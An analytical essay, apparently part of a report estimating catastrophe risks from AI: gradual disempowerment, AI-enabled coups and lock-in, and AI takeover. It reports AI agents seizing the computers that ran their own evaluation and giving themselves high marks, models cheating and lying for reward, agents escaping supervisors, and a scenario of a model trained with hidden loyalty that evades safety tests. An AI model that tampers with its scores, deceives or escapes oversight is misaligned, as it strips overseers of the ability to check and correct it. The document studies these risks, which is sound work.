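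El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, education and income instead of life stories. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaigns rose again, by 18 and 19 per cent on average. Disinformation in campaigns did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. There is little independent evidence. In August 2026, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* still described the pattern as untested in long competitions between models not specially trained to win.

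Related experiments suggest that deception is common but doesn't always help. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents bidding for work usually deceived without being told to. When the researchers explicitly allowed deception, GPT-5's bids contained more of it, but the agents didn't win more often. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) reports simulated markets that collapsed because AI firms kept undercutting one another's prices. Larger models were no better at avoiding this, but a small model trained to avoid it did better than all the leading models.

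Rules can help too. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested sellers under financial pressure. When the market combined reputation scores with warrants, deception nearly disappeared among sellers who faced higher fees or heavy debts. But the warrants made little difference in a price war, where the pressure came from direct competition. The protection also depended on a platform with the power to enforce it on the sellers.

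These experiments matter for h because competitors will choose their AI agents by results, and may get agents with habits nobody wanted. But none of the experiments involved a catastrophe, and a false claim about a watch case is far less serious than one.

### Companies and states that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask why companies and governments serve people at all. Votes and consumer choice are part of the answer, but they give more weight to the fact that companies and governments can't function without people. In the United States, wages make up about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. If AI systems could do all of this work better and more cheaply, people could lose their influence without any AI rebelling:

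1. A company that has people check every decision loses business to one that doesn't.
2. Income moves from wages to whoever owns or controls the AI, so companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want.
3. The government collects its taxes from AI companies and runs its police and army with AI. It gains less from educating its citizens and has less to fear from their protests.
4. Those who profit use their wealth to influence laws and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse.

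Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, countries whose governments live on income such as oil revenue. Their rulers don't depend on taxing citizens, so they face less pressure to give citizens a say. Norway is a partial counterexample, because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that are already strong may therefore survive such wealth. But Norway still needs its citizens to work and serve in its army, so it doesn't show whether those institutions would survive if the state needed citizens for neither.

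People could lose influence while becoming richer. Suppose human incomes grow by 3 per cent a year and the whole economy by 30 per cent. After twenty years, people have 1.8 times their original income, but the economy is 190 times as large, and their share of it has fallen from 100 per cent to about 1 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It isn't yet a catastrophe by this report's definition if people can still vote out a government that ignores them. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford to live.

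The argument assumes that AI keeps improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stopped while companies still needed people for a tenth of the work, those people could strike.

The law can keep people involved if a government can enforce it on all the competing companies. Many countries banned child labour, and companies there could afford to obey because their domestic competitors had to obey too. A government could likewise require human judges or tax AI as heavily as wages. Today's rules often favour AI instead, since an employer must pay payroll taxes and a minimum wage for a person but not for an AI. States have no such enforcer above them, and a country that insists on human officers may fear one that doesn't.

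Kulveit and colleagues add that using one institution to fix another can shift the problem. If the state replaces lost wages with a monthly payment, people no longer rely on employers but rely completely on the state, which no longer needs them.

### Handing over one decision after another

Enhanced humans face the same pressure in their own work. A woman who runs a company with a hundred AI agents might let them choose suppliers because they are better at it. She might then let them set prices, because rivals change theirs every minute and she can't keep up, and later let them choose their own replacements. Each step is sensible, and she still owns the company, but by the end she may no longer understand it well enough to make any of these decisions herself again.

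Suppose each decision she keeps lowers her company's annual growth by one percentage point. If she keeps ten and her rivals keep none, her company might grow by 20 per cent a year and theirs by 30. If the companies start at the same size, hers will be less than half the size of theirs after ten years.

But it is also six times as large as when she started. Fast growth creates slack, or room to do things that don't help her compete, and she can use some of it to stay in charge. She needs no enforcer for this as long as her rivals do nothing more than grow faster than she does. If they can outbid her for electricity or copy her products, she loses that slack unless courts and regulators protect it.

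We can estimate how far this has gone by asking which decisions people could take back without going out of business. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much these systems spend without supervision. Counting the decisions that humans sign off on would miss most of the change, because someone who approves everything an AI proposes has already handed over the decision.

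### Hanson's crowded world

The economist Robin Hanson worked out what extreme competition might look like in *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em" is an emulation, a working copy of a particular person's brain that runs on a computer. Hanson assumes that ems arrive before other kinds of AI can replace people, which now looks unlikely. His book is still useful because the competitors are human minds, enhanced in about the strongest sense possible, so alien values can't explain what happens to them.

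Anyone can copy an em as easily as a file. Suppose it costs $1 an hour to run one and its work earns $2. Making more copies is profitable until there are so many that the wage falls to perhaps $1.05. An em that then spends a tenth of its time on something unprofitable earns about 95 cents an hour and can't pay for its own hardware. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred unusually productive people and to work most of their waking hours. Many would be short-lived copies, made for one task and then ended or retired. He doesn't think they would be miserable, since ems feel no hunger, can live in beautiful virtual houses, and are more productive when rested.

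Surplus resources don't last long in this world. If ems began with a hundred times the resources they needed and their number doubled every month, they would use up the surplus in about seven months, even if resources doubled every year. Limits on copying could preserve the surplus, but somebody would have to enforce them, because anyone who cheated would soon have the most copies.

Hanson expects ordinary humans to lose their jobs but to live well if they own property. He thinks the em economy might double every month, and at that rate $10,000 of investments would grow to about $41 million in a year. He compares these humans to today's pensioners, whom younger people could rob but mostly don't, partly because the same laws protect everyone's savings. This shared protection is the best argument for relying on property, because competing owners still share an interest in secure ownership.

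This argument doesn't cover people who own nothing. Owners still depend on someone to enforce their property rights, and that enforcer needs a reason to keep protecting people who contribute little. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, discusses how property rights could erode, and why aligning AI with humanity might become unpopular, in Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*. Hanson expects ems to think a thousand times faster than humans, so they would see human owners collect income for what felt like centuries.

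A more hopeful reply is that inefficient things often survive because somebody values them. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, but it still has millions of horses because people enjoy riding them and can afford to keep them. The Amish can farm with horses in a country that has nuclear weapons because the state protects their land. Humans in a crowded world could depend on either kind of support to survive, but a horse has no say in its future, so surviving as valued pets would still be a catastrophe under the definition used here.

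### The part of h that comes from competition itself

Careless development mostly changes risks that the estimate already includes. The figures for rogue AIs are based on one serious attempt every fifty years. If competition doubles that rate, the lower estimate of their contribution to h rises from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent a year. Adding a separate entry for carelessness would count the same danger twice. If the first powerful AI takes control of everything, that disaster counts towards r instead.

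The risk of gradually losing control needs a separate estimate. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that AI can replace nearly all human work within fifty years, a 30 per cent chance that people then lose control, and a 50 per cent chance that they can never regain it. These illustrative figures give a risk of about 10 per cent over fifty years, or 0.2 per cent a year on average. If effective laws cut the 30 per cent chance to 10 per cent, the total risk falls to 3.5 per cent, or 0.07 per cent a year.

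The yearly average is misleading for short periods, because the danger is close to zero as long as companies and armies need people. Someone who cares only about the next ten years can almost ignore the danger, but over a century it could exceed the risk of war. The lower figure also requires rules that bind states as well as companies. An authority that could enforce such rules on every state would bring some of the danger r, as worldwide surveillance would.

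## Judge the danger of rule by one person or a small group

A single world authority could remove much of h, but people would then face r. Even rule by a kind dictator can be a catastrophe as defined here, so r for human rulers depends mainly on whether people lose their say in how they are governed and whether they can ever get it back.

### What a single authority could fix

Bostrom lists four problems that a singleton could solve but independent powers might not. Arms races waste resources and can end in ruinous wars. A race to settle space could use up much of what makes space valuable, as a model by Robin Hanson predicts. One state or person could get far ahead and take most of the wealth. Competition could also favour ways of life that nobody would choose, such as life in Hanson's crowded world of emulated minds.

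The benefit could be large. In the earlier illustrative figures, the risk of war between rivals was 2 to 39 per cent over fifty years. An authority that reliably prevented such wars would remove nearly all of that risk.

A singleton, as Bostrom uses the term, could be a democratic world government. Its citizens or their representatives could choose its goals, and it could contain as much variety as a liberal democracy. A world federation might leave schools and hospitals to its members and overrule them only on weapons and the most powerful AI.

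Rule by a democratic country that won the race would differ from rule by one person or a small group. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so if the United States ruled the world and only Americans could vote, the other 96 per cent would have no vote on the highest authority over them. Whether that was a catastrophe would depend on how much power other countries kept over their own affairs.

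Even a well-designed singleton would lack some protections that people have now. When one state ruins its economy, others overtake it, accept its emigrants and show its citizens that something better is possible. Around three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Nobody could leave a world government this way. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep different kinds of society within it to reduce this danger.

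Bostrom also ties the case for central control to the size of the danger. A comment below *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of his later work, quotes him as writing that the reason for global governance and surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that his vulnerable world hypothesis is true. The economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote a chapter on totalitarianism for a book Bostrom co-edited, warns in a post on Econlib (2008) that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government that turns totalitarian. His evidence is that many countries that "did nothing" about poverty grew rich, while some that waged total war on it starved. That is a good reason to be suspicious of emergency powers, but a race to superintelligence may not allow time to see whether patience works, as poverty usually does.

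### The power to refuse

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, thinks AI may remove this kind of protection. In the September 2026 essay that launched the team's blog, he argues that rulers have always had to bargain with the population because they needed its cooperation. David Hume made the same point when he wrote that rulers have only opinion to support them. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Ball worries that states will stop needing people as soldiers, officials and taxpayers. He considers concentration of power the largest AI risk in the long run.

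He warns that people can lose power while they continue to vote, because a written constitution protects nobody from those who can break it without anyone's help.

One way to measure the loss is to count the people who would have to obey an unlawful order for it to succeed. If each participant has an independent 2 per cent chance of exposing a plot, a plot that needs 200 people has less than a 2 per cent chance of staying secret, while one that needs five has a 90 per cent chance.

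Replacing soldiers with AI doesn't have to make coups easier, though. Soldiers carried out past coups, often because they were loyal to a general rather than to the law. Military AI that refused unlawful orders from anyone could protect a constitution better than those soldiers did. The risk depends on whose orders the systems accept and whether people outside the government can check this.

Ball rejects extreme decentralisation. He writes that the balance of power is wrong in a world where any individual can easily harm millions, and also in one where a single company controls the economy. He wants someone to be answerable for high-stakes actions by AI systems and collective controls to be as narrow as possible, but he has not yet turned these principles into a design. He works for one of the companies that could end up with too much power, although he says the views are his own.

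### How AI could help someone seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that Forethought published, describes three ways in which AI could make a power grab easier:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of government or a company replaces staff with AI systems that follow the leader's orders even when the law forbids them.
- **Hidden loyalty.** Someone at an AI developer trains a model that seems to serve everyone but secretly works for one person or group.
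- **Exclusive access.** A few people can use much more capable AI than anyone else and have it plan strategy or design weapons for them.

Open loyalty is the easiest kind to notice, and a legislature could forbid it before the systems are in place. Hidden loyalty is harder to deal with because it can spread. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson says that if AI systems do the research, one disloyal system can pass its loyalty to every model it helps build. Customers, ministries and armies could then adopt models that all serve the same person.

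Exclusive access to advanced AI systems could give someone an enormous staff. Davidson expects that the computing power used to develop such systems could run hundreds of millions of copies, each at least as good as the best humans at the skills needed to gain power. Someone who secretly diverted 1 per cent of that computing power would have the equivalent of a million brilliant people helping them take control.

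These advantages could strengthen older methods of taking power. Davidson counts more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century. Other leaders have built their own forces, or won an election and then dismantled the checks on their power. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for forty years when Hugo Chávez took office, and it lost nearly all of those checks over the next ten to twenty years.

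Davidson also gives reasons why control of AI could become concentrated. Training costs so much that only a handful of companies can compete, and governments might merge their projects for security. Today, hundreds of people work on a leading model, and some would probably notice if a colleague tried to make it disloyal. Once AI can do their jobs, one person at the top could make all the important decisions.

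### One coup from start to finish

In an invented example, a company in a democracy gets nine months ahead of its competitors after AI takes over most of its research. Its chief executive believes that the next government will misuse the technology, so he and three colleagues have the research AI make the next model loyal to him. The company's safety team tests the new model but relies on the research AI for most of the work, and the tests don't detect the loyalty.

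Over the next four years, the tax office, the intelligence service and the army all adopt the model, because foreign rivals are automating and this is the best system available. Then the country has a disputed election. The president refuses to leave, parliament declares his orders void, and the chief executive sides with the president. The army's AI systems treat parliament's orders as invalid. Several generals object, but few of their weapons still work without those systems.

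There is no massacre, the courts stay open, and the next election takes place on time, but AI investigators have already disqualified the most popular opponents. The president soon discovers that his own government also obeys the chief executive, who holds no public office and isn't running for one. People can protest and even strike, but the state no longer needs their work.

He now rules only one country. To form a singleton, he would still have to disarm or outgrow the other powers, so a coup by itself doesn't raise c much. It mainly affects r, because it changes who rules if that country wins.

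Several safeguards could have stopped him. One of the four conspirators might have talked, or a competitor's AI might have tested the model. The government might have bought from several suppliers, kept some army units that people could run without AI, or given parliament its own means of shutting the systems down. If each of these five had an independent 30 per cent chance of stopping the coup, it would succeed only 17 per cent of the time. But if the government relies on the same AI to judge suppliers and look for conspirators, they could all fail together.

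### What sceptics can say

The simplest objection is that coups have mostly happened outside the most mature democracies, and the worst cases of elected leaders becoming dictators didn't start in such countries either. Davidson acknowledges this but replies that AI would introduce new weaknesses into armies. This prediction is plausible, but the historical record should count for more while people still fill most posts.

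A sceptic can also doubt that anyone will have exclusive access, because several companies have similar models and a government can cut off a data centre's electricity. This objection holds while rivals are a few months behind and progress is steady. It fails if automated research turns a small lead into a large one, which would also make c high.

Davidson's argument also assumes that AI does what its operators want. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents did things that nobody had asked for. Using agents like these in a plot would be a serious risk, which might deter a careful person. But a commenter on *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, points out that a leader who tries anyway has to trust the AI with power and can't easily use people to control it, so a misaligned system could take the power for itself. Unreliable AI therefore makes a human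 dictator less likely, but partly because it makes an AI ruler more likely.

The replacement doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe counts more against a singleton than against a coup, because someone who controls a government's own systems can stage a coup without a weapon that could defeat everyone else.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* considers a permanent totalitarian regime not particularly likely, because it would face serious technical problems and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world. A singleton would already have overcome the rest of the world, so this judgement is more useful for estimating whether a singleton forms than for estimating r.

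### Who would end up in charge

Even if a person picked at random would rule the world decently, someone who seized power might not, because ruthless people may be more likely to try. Suppose 5 per cent of those in a position to seize power would rule ruthlessly, and they are twenty times as likely as the others to try. Then 51 per cent of those who try are ruthless. If the ruthless are only three times as likely to try, the figure is 14 per cent.

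The way someone takes power also affects what kind of person ends up ruling. Someone who wins through hidden loyalties has deceived colleagues for years, and someone who wins by striking first was willing to risk millions of lives. A negotiated authority would favor people who can keep a coalition together, which is less alarming but doesn't guarantee that they are decent.

Some people would seize power because they feared that somebody worse was about to. They might rule more gently, but the same fear would give them a reason to keep power. Still, some victors have handed power back. George Washington gave up command of a victorious army, and the officers who overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in April 1974 held free elections a year later.

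In *Coups and Democracy*, Marinov and Goemans (2014) found that most successful coups before 1991 installed lasting rulers, while most of those after 1991 led to competitive elections. They attribute the change to international pressure, and found that countries dependent on Western aid were the first to hold elections. A world ruler would face no such pressure, so the coups before 1991 are probably a better guide to what that ruler would do.

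The members of a small group can restrain each other, which may make the group seem safer than one person, but it may not last. In mid-1924, seven men sat on the Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Union. By the end of 1940, Stalin had had five of the other six killed, and the sixth had shot himself to avoid arrest. AI could help a ruling group prevent such a takeover if the AI systems acted only with the agreement of several members. But if one member controlled the systems, that member could use them to get rid of the others faster than Stalin did.

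### Deaths under dictators and deaths in war

Some people compare the two dangers by counting the dead. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist Rudolph Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, more than four times the number he counted as killed in battle. Dictatorships were responsible for most of the murders. He later raised his total for the century to 262 million, partly because he decided to count the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward as murder.

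Historians dispute many of these figures. Rummel attributed about 62 million deaths to the Soviet government, tens of millions of them under Stalin. After historians gained access to Soviet archives, Timothy Snyder estimated that Stalin's government deliberately killed about six million civilians, or nine million if foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps are included. Estimates of deaths in the Great Leap famine range from about 15 million to 55 million, and scholars disagree about how many of the deaths were murder rather than the result of disastrous policy.

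The comparison with war also depends on how we categorize deaths. Counts of battle deaths exclude civilians who died from bombing or hunger. If we count those civilians, the Second World War killed at least 70 million people. That total includes the Holocaust, which a dictatorship carried out during a war it had started, so the Holocaust is evidence about the danger of both unchecked rulers and conflict between states.

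None of these dictators ruled the world, and it isn't clear whether a world ruler would kill more people or fewer. A singleton would face no foreign armies like those that ended Hitler's rule. But dictators often use foreign enemies to justify repression, and one reader replied to Caplan's 2005 Econlib post that a world federation would deprive a would-be despot of that excuse. The counts are a good reason to fear unchecked power, but they don't help much in estimating r, because all these regimes left survivors who could still recover some say over their future.

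### Whether such rule would last

In that post, Caplan observes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet government killed far fewer people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to more normal lives after Mao died.

Caplan thinks a totalitarian regime lasts only if it solves the problem of succession, which is to find new leaders who believe in the system as much as the last ones did. But a regime with freer rivals must let its future leaders learn from the outside world or fall behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith. Alexander Yakovlev, for example, spent a year at Columbia University in New York before he helped design Gorbachev's reforms. Caplan concludes that the greatest dangers are movement towards world government, which would remove the rivals, and technology that solves the problem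 of succession.

If a new leader takes over every 25 years and has a one-in-three chance of loosening control, a regime has a 20 per cent chance of surviving four successions unchanged. If technology cuts the chance of loosening to 1 per cent, the chance of survival rises to 96 per cent. There would also be fewer successions if rulers lived longer. North Korea's ruling family has already kept power through two successions while allowing very little contact with the outside world, but this isolation has kept the country poor.

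In his 2008 post, Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. That figure includes the chance that such a government forms at all, so it isn't an estimate of r. If the chance of any world government forming in that period is 20 per cent, his figure implies a one-in-four chance that it would become a lasting tyranny, and if the chance is 50 per cent, one in ten. Caplan also wrote that readers who feared for their own future because of his chapter were taking him too seriously.

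*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI would make it technically possible for a regime to rule for a very long time. People die, and their successors forget or reinterpret the founders' wishes, but a computer can store an exact copy of an AI that understands those wishes. A regime could keep copies in many places, compare them regularly and repair any that had changed. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption between checks, the chance that two or more are corrupt at once is about three in a million. The regime could use the stored AI to test every new system before giving it power.

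The three conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and enabled it to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They claim this would be possible, not that it will happen. It would require a good solution to alignment, and copying would also preserve any mistake in the original.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* summarises a later paper on developments that could fix the future within our lifetimes, including institutions enforced by AI, global concentration of power and the first immortal beings. Its author is not very confident that these developments will happen. A constitution enforced by AI would work as if James Madison were still alive to settle every dispute about what he meant.

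Wolf Tivy believes that this kind of stability is impossible. In *God Hates Singletons*, a December 2023 essay in the magazine Palladium, he argues that a ruler who transforms the world also undermines the ideas their rule depends on. Americans, for instance, no longer agree on what liberty means. A world government would also have to divide its work among armies, agencies and cities, which would compete for resources even if they shared the same ultimate goals. Without an outside enemy, nothing would force them to cooperate, and they would eventually fight.

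Roman history partly supports him. Rome destroyed Carthage, its greatest rival, in 146 BC, and less than sixty years later a Roman general marched his army on Rome. But copies of an AI may be easier to keep united than Roman generals were. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated closely without a foreign enemy, although only for a few days.

Tivy also relies on theorems by Gödel, Löb and others that limit what a formal system can prove about itself. He notes that researchers at MIRI spent years looking for designs that would provably keep their goals, then gave up. This shows that a ruler's permanent stability would be hard to guarantee, but not that the regime would collapse, because a regime can be reliable for centuries without a proof that it will be.

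Even if Tivy is right, the collapse of a singleton may not help ordinary people. Rome's civil wars ended in rule by emperors, and its subjects gained no vote. If rival factions inherited armies of obedient machines, they would need little popular support, and most people could remain powerless however often their rulers changed. The value of r therefore depends on whether a fallen regime's successors would again depend on people. They probably would if the regime fell early, while human workers were still needed, and probably wouldn't if it fell a century later.

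### An estimate of r for human rulers

We can roughly estimate this danger by multiplying the chance that nearly everyone loses their say by the chance that they never get it back. The inputs in this table are illustrative.

| Who rules | Nearly everyone loses their say | They never regain it | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| An elected world authority that governments negotiated in advance | 20 per cent | 50 per cent | 10 per cent |
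| A democratic country that won the race | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 25 per cent |
| A leader or small group that seized power | 95 per cent | 70 per cent | 67 per cent |

If a human winner of the race is equally likely to be a democratic country or a small group that has seized power, r is about 46 per cent. These figures leave out the chance that the ruler's own AI systems take over.

The gap between the rows comes mostly from the first column, so it matters a lot who wins and how. A democratic country also moves towards the bottom row if it gives its leaders obedient AI before deciding who may command that AI. Governments can guard against this while armies and ministries still depend on people, for example by having outsiders test AI systems for hidden loyalties and by letting courts and legislatures block unlawful orders. These safeguards will be much harder to introduce once a ruler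 can manage without human cooperation.

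## Judge the danger of rule by one AI system

An AI might rule the world because it seized power from the people who built it, or because people gave it power, hoping it would govern better than they do. An AI that seized power would probably not give people back their say, so the main question in that case is how likely a seizure is. An AI that people gave power to might rule kindly and competently, so we also have to ask whether its rule would be a catastrophe at all.

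### Why there would be no second attempt

Engineers usually learn to make dangerous machines safe by watching early versions fail. After two Comet jet airliners broke up in the air in 1954, investigators traced the accidents to metal fatigue, and the designers of later airliners knew what to avoid.

In *a transcription of the ted talk by eliezer yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky says that solving such a new engineering problem on the "first critical try" is a lot to ask. A try is critical if the AI could defeat any attempt to correct it. An AI that ruled alone could stop anyone from changing its aims, so a mistake in them would be permanent. If several AIs checked one another, people might survive the failure of one.

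Suppose each attempt to align an AI has a 60 per cent chance of success. If people could try three times, they would have a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With a single ruling AI, they would get only one attempt, so their chance would stay at 60 per cent.

Testing an AI in advance is of limited help, because an AI that is too weak to seize power has a reason to behave well whatever its aims are. By the rule of thumb used earlier for nuclear war, an AI that passed a thousand tests would have a 0.1 per cent chance of failing the next one. But that rule applies only if the next test resembles the earlier ones, and the AI's first real chance to seize power would be different from them.

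Yudkowsky's argument is less convincing if AI improves in small steps. Weaker systems then fail first, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, and developers can study these failures while they still have control. Each trustworthy generation could also help check the next. This only works if developers can fix the cause of a failure in a weak system before a strong one has the same fault.

### Christiano's evidence

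Paul Christiano doubts that they can yet. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, speaking only for himself. He believes there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that someone trying to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military. His definition covers many AIs as well as a single one, but many copies of one model might act much like a single ruler.

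His first evidence comes from training, where developers reward models for high scores and the models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

Christiano thinks the attack on Hugging Face followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would. The agents ended up controlling the computers that ran their own evaluation. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports that this took less than a week and that the agents then began to give themselves high marks. According to Christiano, the main differences from a takeover were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. The incident is therefore good evidence that AI agents will seize computers for a trivial reason, but much weaker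 evidence about whether they would go on to seize a country.

He thinks a stronger agent that has tampered with its scores could have a reason to go further, because it keeps those scores only until somebody notices. It would therefore prefer people to be distracted or to depend on systems it has hacked. It might take over its own company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, and each gain would make the next one easier.

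He also expects AI to become much stronger soon. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thinks AI achieved more in mathematics during October than people had in the previous decade, and that research on AI could speed up similarly. Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that he gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path.

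### What the coin flip means

Christiano says the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. El Diario de Sonora's account leaves out that condition, which makes his forecast sound worse than it is. He hopes the real chance is much lower because people won't take the fastest route. He still considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies, but gives no figure for it. He adds that any number is subjective, and that somebody else might say 10 or 90 per cent.

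Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Christiano as saying that the risk over the next year is closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly more than 10 per cent if developers go at full speed. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, and superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving by then, the full-speed figure implies a more than 30 per cent chance that superintelligence takes over once it exists, which is roughly consistent with the coin flip.

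The precautions he wants would mostly let people stop AI development in time. He argues that laboratories should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If a laboratory stopped after finding that its new model was dangerous, but China had already stolen the model, the laboratory would be in a close race and would find it very hard not to resume. His third lecture also calls for transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination.

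These measures would buy time for alignment research, which may not succeed. Patel reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he puts the chance that his own research centre succeeds closer to 10 per cent than to 50. Several weak approaches could still have a good chance together. If four approaches each had an independent 30 per cent chance of working, there would be a 76 per cent chance that at least one worked. But they might all fail for the same reason, and people would have to know which one had worked before they relied on it.

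### A lower estimate

Joe Carlsmith, whose definition of catastrophe this comparison uses, made a lower estimate in his 2022 report on power-seeking AI. He divided the path to a catastrophe before 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI that plans strategically and outperforms them at important tasks | 65 per cent |
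| They have strong incentives to build it | 80 per cent |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40 per cent |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65 per cent |
| These systems permanently disempower nearly all humans | 40 per cent |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95 per cent |

Multiplied together, these give about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

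The first two steps look much more certain in 2026 than they did when Carlsmith wrote. If we set both to 100 per cent and keep the others unchanged, the total is about 10 per cent. To reach Christiano's 50 per cent, the third, fourth and fifth steps would need probabilities of roughly 80, 90 and 75 per cent. Part of the difference arises because Christiano's estimate assumes that developers build AI in the easiest way, while Carlsmith was estimating what people would actually do. Developers who take the easiest way will skip the harder parts of alignment, which makes the third and fourth steps more likely.

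The disagreement over the fifth step is more serious. Mowshowitz thinks many people disagree with Christiano about whether an incident like the one in July could snowball until nobody could reverse it. In the milder endings he lists, the AI might get its reward and lose interest in further control, or decide that a takeover was too risky, or people might notice in time. Each ending is plausible for one incident, but with many incidents a year, every one of them would have to end mildly. If a strong AI went out of control five times and each case had a 10 per cent chance of snowballing, the chance that at least one did would be 41 per cent.

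Slower progress would also lower the risk, because developers could fix each generation before they built the next. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports two AI forecasters' estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AIs better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil puts it at about 20 per cent and Daniel Kokotajlo at above 50 per cent. Neither figure is an estimate of takeover, but if such an explosion led to a takeover half the time, the risk by 2029 would be about 10 per cent on Erdil's figure and more than 25 per cent on Kokotajlo's.

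*AI as Normal Technology* rejects the assumptions behind all these numbers. It predicts that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people and organisations will mostly keep control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI. It calls the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and gives no probabilities. Adoption may well be slow in hospitals and factories, but that is less reassuring about a takeover that starts inside an AI laboratory, where new models are used immediately and agents have already escaped their supervisors.

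On this evidence, an estimate from 10 to 50 per cent seems defensible for a fast race, but the lower end holds only if people usually catch failures before they spread.

### Whether a human who seized power would be worse

Whether a person or an AI takes over might matter less than we think. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad, but he calls the piece a rough research note and is not very confident in it.

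He first compares average conduct. People fall far short of their own moral standards, while the AI models he knew were patient, honest and kind. He attributes this difference to what each was rewarded for. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life often does too. Developers reward models for appearing helpful and kind, and can monitor their behaviour and some of their reasoning far more closely than any society monitors its citizens.

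Second, he argues that we should compare the kind of AI that would seize power with the kind of person who would, rather than comparing averages. An AI takeover would mean that alignment had failed, so we should expect that AI's values to be worse than average. We should expect the same of a human who seized power, since such people are more likely than most to be self-obsessed, manipulative or callous.

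The main objection is that we know far less about AI values than about human ones. Most people like friendship, games and love, whereas an AI might care about something people would find worthless. If AI values vary more than human values, AIs could be better on average and still make worse usurpers. Suppose we score values so that higher is better, with people averaging 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AIs averaging 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If every person or AI scoring below −2 would seize power, 2 per cent of people and 16 per cent of AIs would do it, and those people would average −2.4 while those AIs would average −3.6.

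Davidson raises this objection himself and gives two replies. He doubts that AIs will care about anything very alien, since they learn human concepts from human data. More importantly, he argues that even a person or AI with excellent goals might seize power to achieve them, and that respect for laws and other people's freedom, rather than good goals, holds most people back. The AI equivalent of this respect is corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction. A takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI corrigible, but only moderate evidence that they had given it bad values.

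We can add this reply to the same example. If the shares that seize power stay at 2 and 16 per cent, but willingness to seize power is only loosely related to values, with a correlation of 0.3, the human usurpers average −0.7 and the AIs −0.4. The AIs therefore score better on average, but above a correlation of about 0.45 the humans do. Nobody has measured this correlation for AIs, and the scores are invented.

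Davidson adds that people are more likely than AIs to be sadistic or vengeful, and that a superintelligent ruler would avoid stupid and damaging mistakes. But a human ruler who takes advice from AI would avoid those mistakes too. A cruel person may also behave better once nobody threatens their position, because much bad behaviour is a way to get ahead.

The first step of the case is the weakest. In his January 2025 note, Davidson warned that future models would spend most of their training on tasks that a computer scores automatically, which rewards success more than kindness. Christiano's evidence suggests that this has happened and that the models also learned to cheat. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice. A model that is pleasant in conversation may have learned little about how to treat people who get in the way of a high score.

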